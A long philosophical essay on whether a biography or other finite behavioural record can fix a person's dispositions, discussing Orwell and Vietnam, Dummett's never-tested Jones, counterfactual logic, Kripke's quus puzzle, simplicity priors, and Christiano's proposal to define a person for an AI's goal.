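# Whether a biography or other finite record of behaviour can determine a person's dispositions

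## What it means for a record to fix a person's dispositions

George Orwell, the author of *Animal Farm* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, died in January 1950, about fifteen years before the United States sent combat troops to Vietnam. Four volumes of his essays, journalism and letters contain nearly all his non-fiction from 1920 onwards apart from his books, and an official biography came out in 1980. Someone could read all of this carefully and still not know whether Orwell would have supported the American war.

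Many people have thought they knew what Orwell would have said about events after his death. In January 1969 the novelist Mary McCarthy, reviewing four volumes of his writings, speculated about his view of the Vietnam War. Readers disagree even about her answer. In a letter published that July in The New York Review of Books, Gabriel Jansicas of New York complained that she had come to "no final conclusion", but according to the Virginia Quarterly Review, she claimed that Orwell would have supported the war. Jansicas himself was "quite certain" that Orwell would have refused to keep silent about killings by the Communist side. An essay in Commonweal concludes from the same writings that he would have condemned the American bombing of South-East Asia. Norman Podhoretz, a leading American neoconservative, considered Orwell's later politics more broadly in *If Orwell were alive today* (Harper's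 Magazine, 1983). By Commonweal's account, he argued that Orwell might in time have turned to the right. A month later he and the journalist Christopher Hitchens disputed the point in *An Exchange on Orwell* (Hitchens and Podhoretz, 1983). The Los Angeles Times' *Orwell, right or wrong?* quotes the critic Louis Menand, who described Orwell's fans as eager to suggest that "a writer who approved of little would approve of them".

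These readers could all have read Orwell correctly. Jansicas started from *Homage to Catalonia*, in which Orwell reported Communist crimes during the Spanish Civil War, and assumed that he would have done the same for Vietnam. The Commonweal essayist started from Orwell's five years as a colonial officer in Burma, and assumed that a man who had learnt to see the Burmese as people would have seen Cambodian villagers under bombardment the same way. The essayist then raises a difficulty, a wartime column in which Orwell defended the bombing of German civilians, and answers it by arguing that Britain faced a kind of emergency in its war against Hitler that America did not face in South-East Asia. That may well be right, but it is still the essayist's judgement about which circumstances would have mattered to Orwell.

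A *disposition* is a tendency to act, feel or answer in a certain way if certain circumstances arise, whether or not they ever do. A *behavioural record* is any finite body of evidence of what a person did, said or wrote, such as a biography, letters, interview transcripts or survey answers. An *unaddressed question* is one on which the record contains no statement or act by the person, such as the Vietnam war in Orwell's case. *Underdetermination* occurs when incompatible accounts of a person fit the same record. Choosing between them requires *background assumptions*, which are what one takes for granted about people in general or about people of a certain kind.

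Bernard Crick, Orwell's official biographer, writes in *George Orwell* that he began by hoping to know his subject's character well enough to supply the motives where the documents ran out. He gave up that hope, deciding that we know people only by observing their behaviour in a variety of situations. He thought a biographer too confident in his judgement of character ends up writing "speculative teleology", an account of what the man should have done had he lived differently or longer. This is good advice for a historian, but in ordinary life we depend on the kind of conclusions Crick avoids. Lloyd (2022), in *Character and Culture in Social Cognition*, gives the example of someone who accidentally kicks a football into a grumpy old man's garden and reasonably expects a rebuke.

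### Dispositions as conditionals

A grumpy old man is grumpy even while he sleeps, just as a glass is fragile on a shelf where nothing strikes it. The obvious way to explain this is with a conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the simple version, which the philosophers Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed: a thing has the disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. On this account, a brave person is one who would, for example, stand firm or go back for a wounded friend if danger arose. Danger need never arise, though philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact about the person's courage if it doesn't.

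Ryle thought that no single conditional could capture a belief. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* quotes him as holding that beliefs are tendencies to do "things of lots of different kinds". Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin tells others so without hesitation, agrees with people who say it and objects to people who deny it. Bravery seems similar. Gunfire, surgery and a hostile public meeting all test it, so if a record covers only how someone behaved under gunfire, we have to infer how they would behave in the other situations.

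The simple conditional is also wrong in some cases. A fragile glass in good packing is still fragile, even though it would not break if struck. The packing *masks* the disposition. A live wire might be attached to a device that makes it dead whenever a conductor touches it, so the wire would not conduct if touched. Philosophers call a disposition *finkish* when the event that should trigger it removes it. Dispositions can also be *mimicked*. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break if struck within earshot of a man who hates the squeak of styrofoam so much that he would tear the dish apart.

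All three problems arise with people. A frank woman may say nothing frank in front of her employer, whose presence masks her frankness. A man who is open-minded on some question may become stubborn as soon as someone asks him to take a side, so asking him removes the open-mindedness it was meant to reveal. A timid soldier may charge because his officer is standing behind him with a pistol.

David Lewis proposed a repair in *Finkish Dispositions*. In simplified form, a thing has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause it to do M. The wire counts as live because its free electrons would have carried the current if the device had not interfered. Such an underlying state is the disposition's *categorical basis*. The repair handles finks, but Schlosser points out in *Lewis’ conditional analysis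 of dispositions revisited and revised* that it fails on masks. According to Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, no conditional account yet handles every counterexample. A biographer doesn't need to settle that dispute, but B matters for biography. In a person, it is presumably some state of the brain, which no letter or interview contains.

Orwell's case is somewhat finkish, because to face the question of Vietnam in 1965 he would have had to live another fifteen years, and those years would have changed him. So "what would Orwell have thought?" combines two questions. The first is what the Orwell of January 1950 would have said if a visitor to his bedside had described the war to him. The second is what he would have said in his sixties, after living through the Korean war and his own worldwide fame. The surviving writings are evidence about the dying man,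 and they bear on the older one only through assumptions about how people change.

### Three senses of "determine"

In the strictest sense, a record determines a disposition if it logically entails it, so that nobody could have that record and lack the disposition. Records of behaviour hardly ever entail dispositions in this way. Someone who never acts bravely may still be brave if something masked the disposition throughout their life, and a timid person may perform a brave act because they are being threatened. A record does entail some modest facts about ability, such as that a woman who ran a mile in six minutes on Tuesday was able to do so on Tuesday.

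More often people mean that the record makes the disposition probable, given background assumptions. Those assumptions, stated as probabilities, are called a *prior*. Two readers with different priors can reason correctly from the same letters and reach different probabilities for the disposition.

A record can also fix a disposition in a practical sense, by narrowing it enough for a stated purpose. Crick sees "no mystery about the general character" of Orwell's politics, which from 1936 onwards were on the left wing of the Labour Party or to the left of it. That is enough for an editor choosing pieces for an anthology of British socialist essays, but somebody who wanted to put Orwell's name to a petition about Vietnam would need to know much more.

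These senses can differ greatly. Suppose a survey has 20 yes-or-no questions and a record gives one person's answers to 12 of them. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sets of answers to the whole survey, and the 12 known answers cut that number by a factor of 4,096, to 2⁸ = 256. Yet this reduction doesn't help predict the person's answer to a thirteenth question, because 128 of the remaining sets contain a yes to it and 128 contain a no.

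Logic can rule out some of the 256 possibilities only if we add another background assumption, that the person is consistent. A consistent person who wants to ban all hunting, for example, would not want to keep fox-hunting. But Crick remarks that Orwell did not always seem aware of the obvious contradictions that could arise among his own favourite themes.

Suppose that 70% of the people who share the 12 answers say yes to the thirteenth question. If a predictor knows nothing else, the record supports a probability of 0.7 that this person will say yes. That probability describes similar people and does not determine this person's answer. One round of answers cannot show whether 70% of the group always say yes and the rest always say no, or whether everyone in the group wavers and says yes 70% of the time. Asking everyone again would distinguish the two cases. *Test-retest consistency*, which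 is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later, would be 100% in the firm group and 58% among the waverers (0.7² + 0.3², if the two occasions are independent).

The figure also depends on the comparison group. If only 40% of the people who gave the same 12 answers and grew up abroad say yes, the estimate falls to 0.4 when the predictor learns that the person grew up abroad, even though the person has not changed.

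A predictor can also be fairly accurate on each question and still be unlikely to get them all right. If it has a 0.7 chance of being right on each of the eight open questions, and its errors are independent, it gets 5.6 of them right on average but gets all eight right only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058). That last figure would be higher, perhaps much higher, if errors tended to occur together. Still, anyone who presents all eight predictions as the person's opinions will usually include at least one that the person does not hold.

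### A view left out and a view never formed

A record may leave a question unanswered because it omits the person's view, or because the person had no view and would have had to form one. Crick lists opera and sport among the subjects that Orwell's journalism rarely touched. Orwell may still have had a firm opinion of opera in 1949, and if he did, a letter discovered tomorrow could reveal it. But he had no opinion in 1949 about an American war of 1965, so no undiscovered letter could reveal one.

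Silence in a record is weak evidence that the person had no view, because views drop out of records for many reasons. Some losses are accidental. Orwell's letters to his agent survive as a continuous series from 1930 to 1949, Crick reports, but somebody destroyed the agent's letters to him. Other omissions come from editing. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Jansicas objected to the suspicion that Orwell cared little about the extermination camps, which rested on the absence of "Auschwitz" and "genocide" from the index to the four volumes. He pointed out that Orwell's widow and Ian Angus had made the selection and that Orwell had no say in it. Fear can remove a view more thoroughly than accident or editing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a Muscovite who believes in 1937 that Stalin's purges are morally wrong and keeps it to himself. A film of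 everything he did and said that year would leave out the opinion, although he has it, feels it, and perhaps repeats it silently to himself.

In a 1994 paper, the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. A *dispositional belief* is one that a person already holds but is not currently thinking about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. She thinks about this belief while watching a sparrow take a dust bath, and she still holds it when she turns to something else. A *disposition to believe* is a readiness to form a belief that one does not yet have. Suppose Eve has never heard of the shoebill, a large grey African bird, and so has no beliefs about it. She still has a disposition to believe something about its looks, because she would soon form an opinion if she saw a photograph.

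The border between what a person believes and what she would merely work out is not sharp. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. One proposal is that people implicitly believe whatever they could swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs. But swiftness is a matter of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief observes, so the proposal does not draw a sharp line. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* goes further and defends "in-between" cases, where it is not quite right to say either that a person has the belief or that she lacks it.

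The difference matters greatly for predicting or simulating a person. If Eve already has the belief, a prediction about it is right or wrong about something that exists. If she has only a disposition to believe, her answer also depends on how she forms the belief: which photograph she sees first, how the question is worded, what her friends say. She might find a shoebill chick cute and a glaring adult hideous, so she could reach opposite opinions of the species by two equally ordinary routes, and either opinion would be her own. Evidence that people often lack settled views even on serious matters suggests that such cases are not rare. A simulated Orwell's opinion on Vietnam likewise depends on what he is supposed to have read after 1950 and whom he is supposed to have quarrelled with, and Orwell's writings do not determine either.

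Nine cases follow. Three come from philosophy and economics, where the limits can be shown exactly: a man who died without ever facing danger, a list of sums that fits more than one rule, and a shopper whose past purchases limit what the next one can be. The other six concern real people: schoolchildren whom psychologists tested for honesty, relatives who had to say what an incapacitated patient would want, a thousand people whom researchers simulated from two-hour interviews, models built from a person's own writings, the poet John Keats and his surviving writings, and dead people whom others have made to speak on matters their records don't cover.

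## A man who died without ever facing danger

In his 1959 paper "Truth", the British philosopher Michael Dummett imagined a man called Jones, now dead, who never encountered danger. Was Jones brave? Even a biographer who had filmed his whole life would have no footage of him standing firm against danger or running from it.

*Dispositions and Anti-Realism* (A. C. H. Wright, 1971) quotes Dummett's account of a dispute between two people, A and B, over whether the statement "Either Jones was brave or he was not" must be true. B says that Jones could have been brave without ever meeting danger, since it could be true that he would have acted bravely if he had met it. A accepts this but adds that we might learn a great deal about Jones and still have no grounds for saying either that he would have acted bravely or that he would not. If B still insists that one or the other must be true, B has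 to suppose either that some ordinary fact would settle the question if we knew it, or that there is a fact of an extraordinary kind, "perhaps known only to God".

If the fact is extraordinary, Dummett says, B must be picturing Jones's character as a kind of spiritual mechanism inside him, which controls how he acts and which other people detect only through his actions. On this picture, courage either was part of the mechanism or wasn't, and danger would only have revealed which. Dummett thinks that no sophisticated person will believe this. A materialist may replace the spiritual mechanism with a physiological one, but Dummett considers that belief equally blind. The alternative is A's conclusion, that "Jones was brave" need not be either true or false. Dummett's reason is that we learn the word "brave" by learning what justifies us in calling someone brave, so if "Jones was brave" is true,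 a fact of that sort must make it true, not a hidden state of which nobody has direct knowledge.

Accepting A's conclusion means giving up realism about character. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett* defines a realist about a subject as someone who holds that every statement about it is determinately true or false, even if no evidence could ever settle which. An anti-realist sees no guarantee of this. A person can be a realist about some subjects and not others, so A can doubt that there is a fact about Jones's courage without doubting that there is one about whether he owned a dog. A. C. H. Wright compares the question about Jones with the question whether Richard III killed Edward V. A historian living at the time could have watched the murder, if there was one, whereas nobody could ever have watched Jones being brave.

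Dummett's example is more extreme than it first looks. A man who never faced physical danger might still have told his employer unwelcome truths, or fainted at the sight of a needle, and either fact would be some evidence about how he would have behaved in a fire. Dummett's gap arises only if there is no evidence of this kind either, and most real biographies would contain a little.

Defining anyone who has never done anything brave as "not brave" would settle the question, but the definition would cover every sheltered person, including those who would have been heroes. A. C. H. Wright objects that a philosopher who defines character by behaviour must name the behaviour that shows a man not to be brave, and that an absence of behaviour is not enough. Crispin Wright, in *Dummett and Revisionism*, considers a rule, modelled on one in mathematics, that lets us deny a statement once we know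 that no evidence for it can ever turn up. The rule would let us deny both that Jones was brave and that he was a coward.

### A state of Jones's brain

The realist's best answer appeals to the categorical basis of courage, presumably a state of the brain. According to A. C. H. Wright, the realist holds that Jones either had this basis or lacked it. If so, we only lack evidence about whether he was brave. While Jones was alive, a scientist with a good enough scanner and theory could have found out without exposing him to danger.

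Dummett was too harsh in calling this belief blind. Damage to certain parts of the brain can leave a person almost without fear, and a sedative can calm a nervous person, so we have good reason to think that the state of Jones's brain would have affected how he acted in danger. It is harder to show that all brave people share some state that everyone else lacks. A. C. H. Wright admits that some of his arguments assume that a person either has the basis or lacks it. He also allows that it is not absurd to say that some people neither have nor lack a given character trait.

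Suppose Jones's brain did settle how he would have acted in any fully described situation. The description would have to include how thick the smoke was, who was shouting from upstairs and how Jones had slept. "If Jones had met danger" specifies none of this, and it covers house fires, fierce dogs and armed robbers, at 20 and at 60. Suppose also that Jones would have stood firm in 70 out of 100 fully described dangers. That would be a definite fact about him that no record contains, and to that extent the realist is right. But it wouldn't give a yes or no answer to Dummett's question. Whether Jones would have acted bravely "if he had met danger" depends on which dangers the speaker has in mind, and our use of the word "brave" determines whether 70 out of 100 is enough.

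Even a full description would not be enough if the processes in Jones's brain were partly random. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, describe 100 exactly similar fair coins that land randomly when flipped, but are never flipped. If there is a fact about how each would have landed, perhaps the first would have landed tails and the second heads, but nothing about the coins or the rest of the world could account for the difference. Similarly, if there were 100 exact duplicates of Jones, each with an 80% chance of going into a particular burning house, around 80 would probably have gone in, but no difference between the duplicates would determine which. Nobody knows whether human decisions are random like this. If they are, the basis fixes only the chance that Jones would have gone in, not whether he would have.

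### "Would have" and "might have"

The American philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis disagreed about such cases. Both explained "if A had happened, C would have happened" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. Roughly, the statement is true if C happens in whichever worlds are most like the actual one among those where A happens. Stalnaker held that there is a single closest world. Jones either acts bravely in that world or doesn't, so either "he would have acted bravely" or "he would not have acted bravely" must be true. Logicians call this principle *conditional excluded middle*. Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for closest. If Jones acts bravely in some of them and not in others, both statements are false, and it is true only that he might have done either.

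Ties certainly seem possible. The French composer Georges Bizet and the Italian Giuseppe Verdi could have been compatriots by both being French or both being Italian, and *What If Bizet and Verdi had Been Compatriots?* finds no good reason to call either world closer to ours. Stalnaker replied that when worlds tie, it is indeterminate which one the conditional picks out. As Todd and colleagues explain his proposal, a sentence is true if it is true on every allowable choice of world. "Bizet would have been Italian" is true on some choices and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. "Either he would have been Italian or he would not" is true on every choice, so it is true.

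B could use the same device to defend "Either Jones was brave or he was not" without believing in any hidden mechanism. Crispin Wright works out a version for statements about the past, in which a statement counts as true if it holds in every detailed history of the world that we have no reason to doubt. Jones is brave in some of these histories and not in others, but in each he is one or the other, so the whole statement is true although neither half is. We talk about colours in a similar way when we say that a shade is "either red or orange" but would not call it red or call it orange. So A and B can agree about the logic of the sentence and still disagree about whether there is a fact about Jones that a biographer could miss.

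Stalnaker's principle fits much of how people talk. In *Defending Conditional Excluded Middle*, the philosopher Robert Williams connects it with how conditionals behave after words like "no" and "every". "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" seems to mean the same as "Every student would have failed if they had goofed off". They are equivalent if each student either would have passed or would have failed, but not if some students might have done either. As Matthew Mandelkern notes in *Talking about worlds*, Lewis himself conceded that it sounds contradictory to deny both that Bizet would have been Italian and that he would not have been.

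Todd and colleagues answer that many other words give the same impression, and that it is misleading in those cases. "Fatima doesn't think that Sam is at home" usually conveys that she thinks he is out. But a two-year-old doesn't think that Homer was a real person, and doesn't think that he wasn't. Readers of a record can easily mistake the absence of a belief for the opposite belief. They may go from "nothing in the letters suggests that he thought the war was right" to "he thought the war was wrong", when the letters may support only the first.

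Stalnaker's principle causes more trouble when combined with Lewis's definition of "might", on which "Jones might have run" is the denial of "Jones would not have run". Suppose that Jones might have run. By the definition, it is false that he would not have run. By the principle, if that is false, then he would have run. So Jones would have done whatever he might have done, which is absurd. Stalnaker therefore rejected the definition and took "might" here to mean, roughly, that we are in no position to rule something out.

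Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sides with Lewis and uses his view to answer Dummett. Denying that Jones would have acted bravely is different from asserting that he would have failed to. Suppose that being brave is simply a matter of whether one would act bravely in danger, and that Jones might have done either. Then "Jones was brave" is plainly false, and A cannot cite it as a truth-value gap. This seems right for a man whose courage would have depended on the toss of a coin. It is less convincing if Jones would have stood firm in 70 dangers out of 100. He too might have done either, depending on the danger, but many of us would call him fairly brave.

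### What God might know about Jones

Long before Dummett, theologians had argued about facts known only to God. Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, held that God knows what every possible free creature would freely do in any circumstances, and used this knowledge to decide which world to create. Philosophers call this knowledge *middle knowledge*, or *scientia media*. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, recalls first reading about the doctrine as a teenager, in a book of natural theology by a nineteenth-century Jesuit. According to the book, God knew what a man would have done if he had not died when he did. This claim did not convince her, although nearly everything else in the book did.

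Robert Adams set out the main objection, known as the *grounding objection*, in a 1977 paper. He used a story from the First Book of Samuel, in which David is hiding from King Saul in the town of Keilah. David asks God whether Saul will besiege the town and whether its people will hand him over. God answers yes to both, and David leaves, so neither thing happens. Adams asked what could make it true that Saul would have besieged Keilah if David had stayed. The siege does not follow logically from David's staying, and if Saul was free in Molina's sense, David's staying would not have inevitably caused it either. Adams argued that Saul's character and intentions make the siege only probable, because a free man can act out of character or change his mind. Molina needs the stronger claim that Saul would have besieged the town.

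Alvin Plantinga replied in 1985 that it may be a mistake to demand grounds for claims about what someone would have done. If a man freely told the truth yesterday, we do not normally look for something further that makes it true that he did, and Plantinga asked why we should do so for what he would have done. He was more confident that some of these claims could be true than that every truth needs a ground.

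The comparison gives Plantinga too little support. When a man has told the truth, the statement that he did so describes something that happened. Saul's siege of Keilah never happened, so on Plantinga's view the claim about it is true without any such event to describe. Todd and colleagues raise the same worry about their coins. If there are bare facts about how unflipped coins would have landed, current physics includes none of them, and it is hard to see how anyone could discover them. A determinist can avoid the difficulty by saying that Saul's brain and circumstances together settled what he would do. Molina could not say this, because he thought that an act settled in that way would not be free.

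### How many children had Lady Macbeth?

Shakespeare's Lady Macbeth says that she has breastfed a baby, but the play does not specify how many children she has had. In 1933 the critic L. C. Knights used the question as the title of an essay that mocked critics for treating characters in plays as people with lives offstage. Lewis explained in "Truth in Fiction" (1978) why questions like this have no answer. Roughly, a statement is true in a story if it holds in every possible world where someone tells the story as known fact and that is otherwise as much like ours as possible. Many worlds fit *Macbeth* equally well. If we take Lady Macbeth at her word, she has had at least one child in all of them, but she has had one in some and three in others, so no particular number is true in the play.

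A story contains more than its author wrote down. Priest points out in *Some New Thoughts on Conditionals* that large doses of arsenic kill people in the world of Sherlock Holmes, although Arthur Conan Doyle never says so. Readers fill in such facts, and what is true in the story can depend on the source they use. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by way of a bell rope. Lewis cites the suggestion that a snake of that species could not climb a rope. Holmes got the case wrong if readers use the facts about snakes, but he solved it if they use what Doyle's contemporaries believed about snakes, as in Lewis's other version of the theory.

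The real Lady Macbeth, an eleventh-century Scottish queen called Gruoch, had a son named Lulach from an earlier marriage. If she also had a daughter whom no chronicler mentioned, anyone who says she had one child is wrong. Nobody could be wrong in that way about the character in the play, or about a character that a language model has just made up.

Dummett imagines Jones as a real man with a blood type and a brain, so a biographer could miss plenty about him. But if A is right, his courage is more like the number of children in the play, because we call people brave based on evidence, and here there is none. The realist seems to have the better case about narrow questions, such as what Jones would have done in one particular fire, at least if his brain was not too random. But A is more convincing on the broad question of whether he was brave, because several answers may fit everything in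 Jones's brain as well as everything in his biography.

### A simulated Jones

Suppose someone builds a simulation of Jones from his letters. The simulated Jones goes into a neighbour's burning house, and the builder claims the real Jones would have done the same. Another builder uses the same letters to produce a simulated Jones who stays outside.

If Dummett is right and the letters contain no evidence either way, neither builder is right or wrong about Jones, because there need be no fact about whether he was brave. The first builder's claim is therefore empty. A realist who thinks that the state of Jones's brain settled the matter will say that one builder is right and the other wrong. On that view, the builder who is right was lucky, because the letters did not record the state of Jones's brain, and nobody can check now that he is dead.

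If Jones might have done either, Lewis would say that both builders are wrong about what he would have done. Stalnaker would say that one of them is right but that it is indeterminate which. A builder who accepts Lewis's view should try to reproduce the chances of each act, not a single act. If Jones had an 80% chance of going into the house, a faithful simulation would go in on about 80 runs out of 100. A single run would be a poor test, because even two perfect copies of Jones would act differently 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2, if their choices are independent). Molina would insist that there is still a right answer about what Jones would have done, so a perfect copy could go in when Jones would have stayed outside.

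## A list of sums that fits more than one rule

Dummett's Jones left no evidence about how he would have behaved in danger. But even a record with thousands of consistent examples of the relevant behaviour may not entail what the person would do next. The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his book on the later philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein.

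Imagine that a woman called Anna has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and we expect her to say 125. Kripke, who told the story about himself, imagined a sceptic who suggests that she has never meant addition by "plus". She has meant another function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

There are 57 × 57 = 3,249 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 56. Even if Anna had done all of them correctly, her answers would fit both plus and quus. If she meant quus, she should now say 5 to be faithful to her past usage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke calls the suggestion that she meant quus "absolutely wild". But it is not logically impossible, so he thinks some fact about Anna's past should refute it.

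The record rules out many functions. "2 + 2 = 4" fits both addition and multiplication, but "2 + 3 = 5" rules out multiplication. Still, infinitely many functions fit all 3,249 sums, because for any number there is a function that fits the record and gives that number for 68 + 57.

Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret a method Anna learnt as well as a list of answers, because any instruction she learnt consists of words or symbols. If she learnt that you can add 68 and 57 by putting 68 marbles and 57 marbles in one heap and counting the heap, the sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the normal way, unless it came from two heaps of which one had 57 or more items, in which case you answer 5.

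Two earlier puzzles are similar to Kripke's. Nelson Goodman called a thing *grue* if it is green before some time t and blue thereafter, so every emerald examined before t fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a villager say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part". Goodman's puzzle is about which prediction the evidence supports, and anyone who waits until t can see which was right. Quine thought that further behaviour could never decide between the translations, because the linguist can always keep either one by changing how he translates other words. Kripke asked what fact about a speaker could make it true that she meant one thing rather than another.

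### Whether Anna's dispositions settle the rule

The obvious answer to Kripke is that Anna was disposed to say 125. Nobody had asked her for 68 + 57, but she would have given the sum if anyone had. Kripke raises three objections to this answer.

Anna's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers, and then her dispositions fit both functions. A defender of dispositions can say that she would give the right sum if she had enough time and memory. Kripke doubts that we know this, since nobody knows what a person with a vastly larger brain would do. If we stipulate that she would still follow the rule she meant, we assume that she meant a particular rule, which is what her dispositions were supposed to explain.

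Looking at how Anna adds is more promising. She works in columns, so she needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a procedure for carrying, and the same steps work for numbers of any length. Her dispositions to perform these steps are finite, but together they define addition for every number. The sceptic can still ask why the steps should continue unchanged after a billion columns. But we call a glass fragile without working out whether it could survive long enough to face every blow that would break it. If that is acceptable, it seems fair to say that Anna is disposed to add without working out whether she could live long enough to finish every sum.

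She is also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose that when she is tired she forgets to carry, so that she would answer 115. If she meant whatever function matched her answers, 115 would be correct and she could never get a sum wrong. The best reply is that she is also disposed to withdraw 115 if a friend points out the missing 1, so her meaning could depend on the answers she would stand by after checking. This handles most slips, but it works less well for someone who clings to a mistake or gives in to a confident friend who is wrong. To exclude those cases, a defender of this reply has to say, without mentioning addition, which corrections count.

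Kripke's last objection is that dispositions concern what Anna would say, whereas meaning concerns what she should say. The relation of meaning to future action, he writes, is "normative, not descriptive". Many philosophers reply that 125 can be the correct answer without Anna being obliged to give it. She may have good reason to say 5, for example, if she wants to mislead a spy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke told a seminar in 2021 that he had only "hypothetical prescriptivity" in mind. On this reading, Anna should say 125 *if* she wants to use "plus" as she did before, which makes the objection much weaker. If some of her dispositions set a standard, it is easy to explain why she should say 125 if she wants to keep to it. It is harder to explain which dispositions set the standard, and this is the problem about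 mistakes again.

### A smaller question than Kripke's

Kripke's sceptic lets Anna know every fact about her past behaviour and states of mind, and still doubts that anything makes it true that she meant plus. A biographer only needs to know whether Anna would say 125 or 5, and that question could have a plain answer even if Kripke is right about meaning. The 3,249 recorded sums don't entail her dispositions, even if Kripke is wrong because those dispositions do fix what she meant.

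If Anna is alive, we can ask her what 68 + 57 is. If she says 125, we can rule out quus, but not a function that differs from addition only when a number reaches 1,000. If she is dead, we can't ask her even about 68 + 57.

Nobody seriously doubts what Anna would have said, but our confidence comes mostly from outside the list of sums. She went to school, schools teach addition, and nobody has ever met a person who quadds. Kripke's Wittgenstein gives other people a similar role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that we judge that someone means green by "green" when her use of the word agrees with ours, so we rely on a community of speakers.

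The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* argues that a set of facts determines meanings only together with a principle that takes us from the facts to the meanings. Without such a principle, one could match the facts with meanings "in any old way". A biographer's background assumptions similarly take us from a record of behaviour to a person's dispositions.

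These assumptions are much less reliable for opinions than for sums, because people who went to the same school often disagree about politics. A newspaper columnist might have supported every strike in his lifetime, all of them by miners, printers and car workers. If the nurses at a local hospital walk out after his death, his columns don't show whether he would have supported them. He may have supported all strikes, or only those that did not put lives at risk, and both rules fit every column he wrote. Unlike quus, neither rule is strange, and many people hold each of them.

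### Choosing the simplest rule

We might choose the simplest rule that fits the record. Plus seems simpler than quus, and "he supported strikes" seems simpler than "he supported strikes that did not put lives at risk".

Kripke rejected the appeal to simplicity as an answer to his sceptic. He argued that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses, but we can't use it to work out what fact they are about, and the sceptic doubts that there is such a fact. The biographer can avoid this objection, because "Anna would say 125" and "Anna would say 5" are clear enough hypotheses. For the biographer, preferring the simpler rule amounts to a background assumption that people tend to follow simple rules.

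That assumption is often false. Suppose a bus company charges half fare to passengers under 16 and full fare to everyone else, and a record of one conductor's work covers only school runs. The simplest rule that fits the record is that he charges everyone half fare. Anybody who knows about buses would expect an age cut-off, although the record contains no sign of one. Human rules are full of exceptions and thresholds, and people often adopt them for reasons that a short record doesn't show.

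Simplicity also depends on the language in which we state the rules. Quus looks complicated because we defined it using "plus". Suppose another language has basic words for quus and for "sus", where x sus y is 5 if both numbers are below 57 and x + y otherwise. Its speakers would have to define addition as "x quus y if both numbers are below 57, and x sus y otherwise", so to them addition would look like the rule that changes oddly at 57.

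The usual mathematical measure of a rule's simplicity, *Kolmogorov complexity*, depends on the choice of programming language. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. To turn it into a prior, one can halve a rule's probability for every extra bit in its program. If plus takes 100 bits and quus takes 120, plus starts out about a million times as probable (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). In a language with quus built in, plus might take 120 bits and quus 100, which would reverse the odds.

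Mathematicians have a partial answer. Any general-purpose programming language can run programs from another through a translator, so changing the language changes the measured complexity of any rule by no more than the length of a translator. If two rules disagree about answers in the record, a long enough record will therefore outweigh the choice of language. But plus and quus both predict all 3,249 answers in Anna's record, so the record doesn't change the odds between them.

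David Lewis proposed that a fair measure of simplicity would use a language whose basic words stand for *natural* properties. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others, because things that share them really resemble one another. Green things resemble one another whenever we look at them, but a grue thing before t would not match one after it. Lewis also thought that, other things being equal, the best interpretation of a person gives her words natural meanings, which favours plus.

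This is a plausible answer to the cases of grue and quus, if we accept that some properties are more natural than others. It helps much less with the columnist. The most natural properties on Lewis's view are ones like mass and charge, and it is hard to see how to derive a ranking of opinions about strikes from them. We need to know which distinctions seemed important to people like him. When economists put limits on a shopper's next purchase, they assume only that her choices are consistent, not that she follows a simple rule.

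### Defining a person by a record and a preference for simplicity

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to define a person mathematically, using a preference for simple models. He wanted to state a goal that a powerful AI could pursue. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *indirect normativity* to mean specifying such a goal through a process that would work out what is valuable, rather than by listing valuable things.

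Christiano's process starts with a person in a box and a record of what she perceives and how she responds. We define her as the simplest model consistent with that record. We then imagine the modelled person in an environment with enormous resources to help her think, and the AI's goal is whatever values she eventually settles on. Christiano offered this as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

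Christiano's proposal relies heavily on simplicity, because the model has to be right about a hypothetical environment that no real person has ever been in. The record can test the model only on ordinary situations.

Christiano had already described how such a definition could fail in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011). He considers a deterministic universe whose laws and starting point have a short description. A program that describes a human brain directly might be longer than one that runs the entire universe and then points to where the person is. The shorter program would reproduce her behaviour perfectly, but it would not give us a model of her alone. It would be unclear how to take her out of that universe and put her somewhere else, as the 2012 proposal requires.

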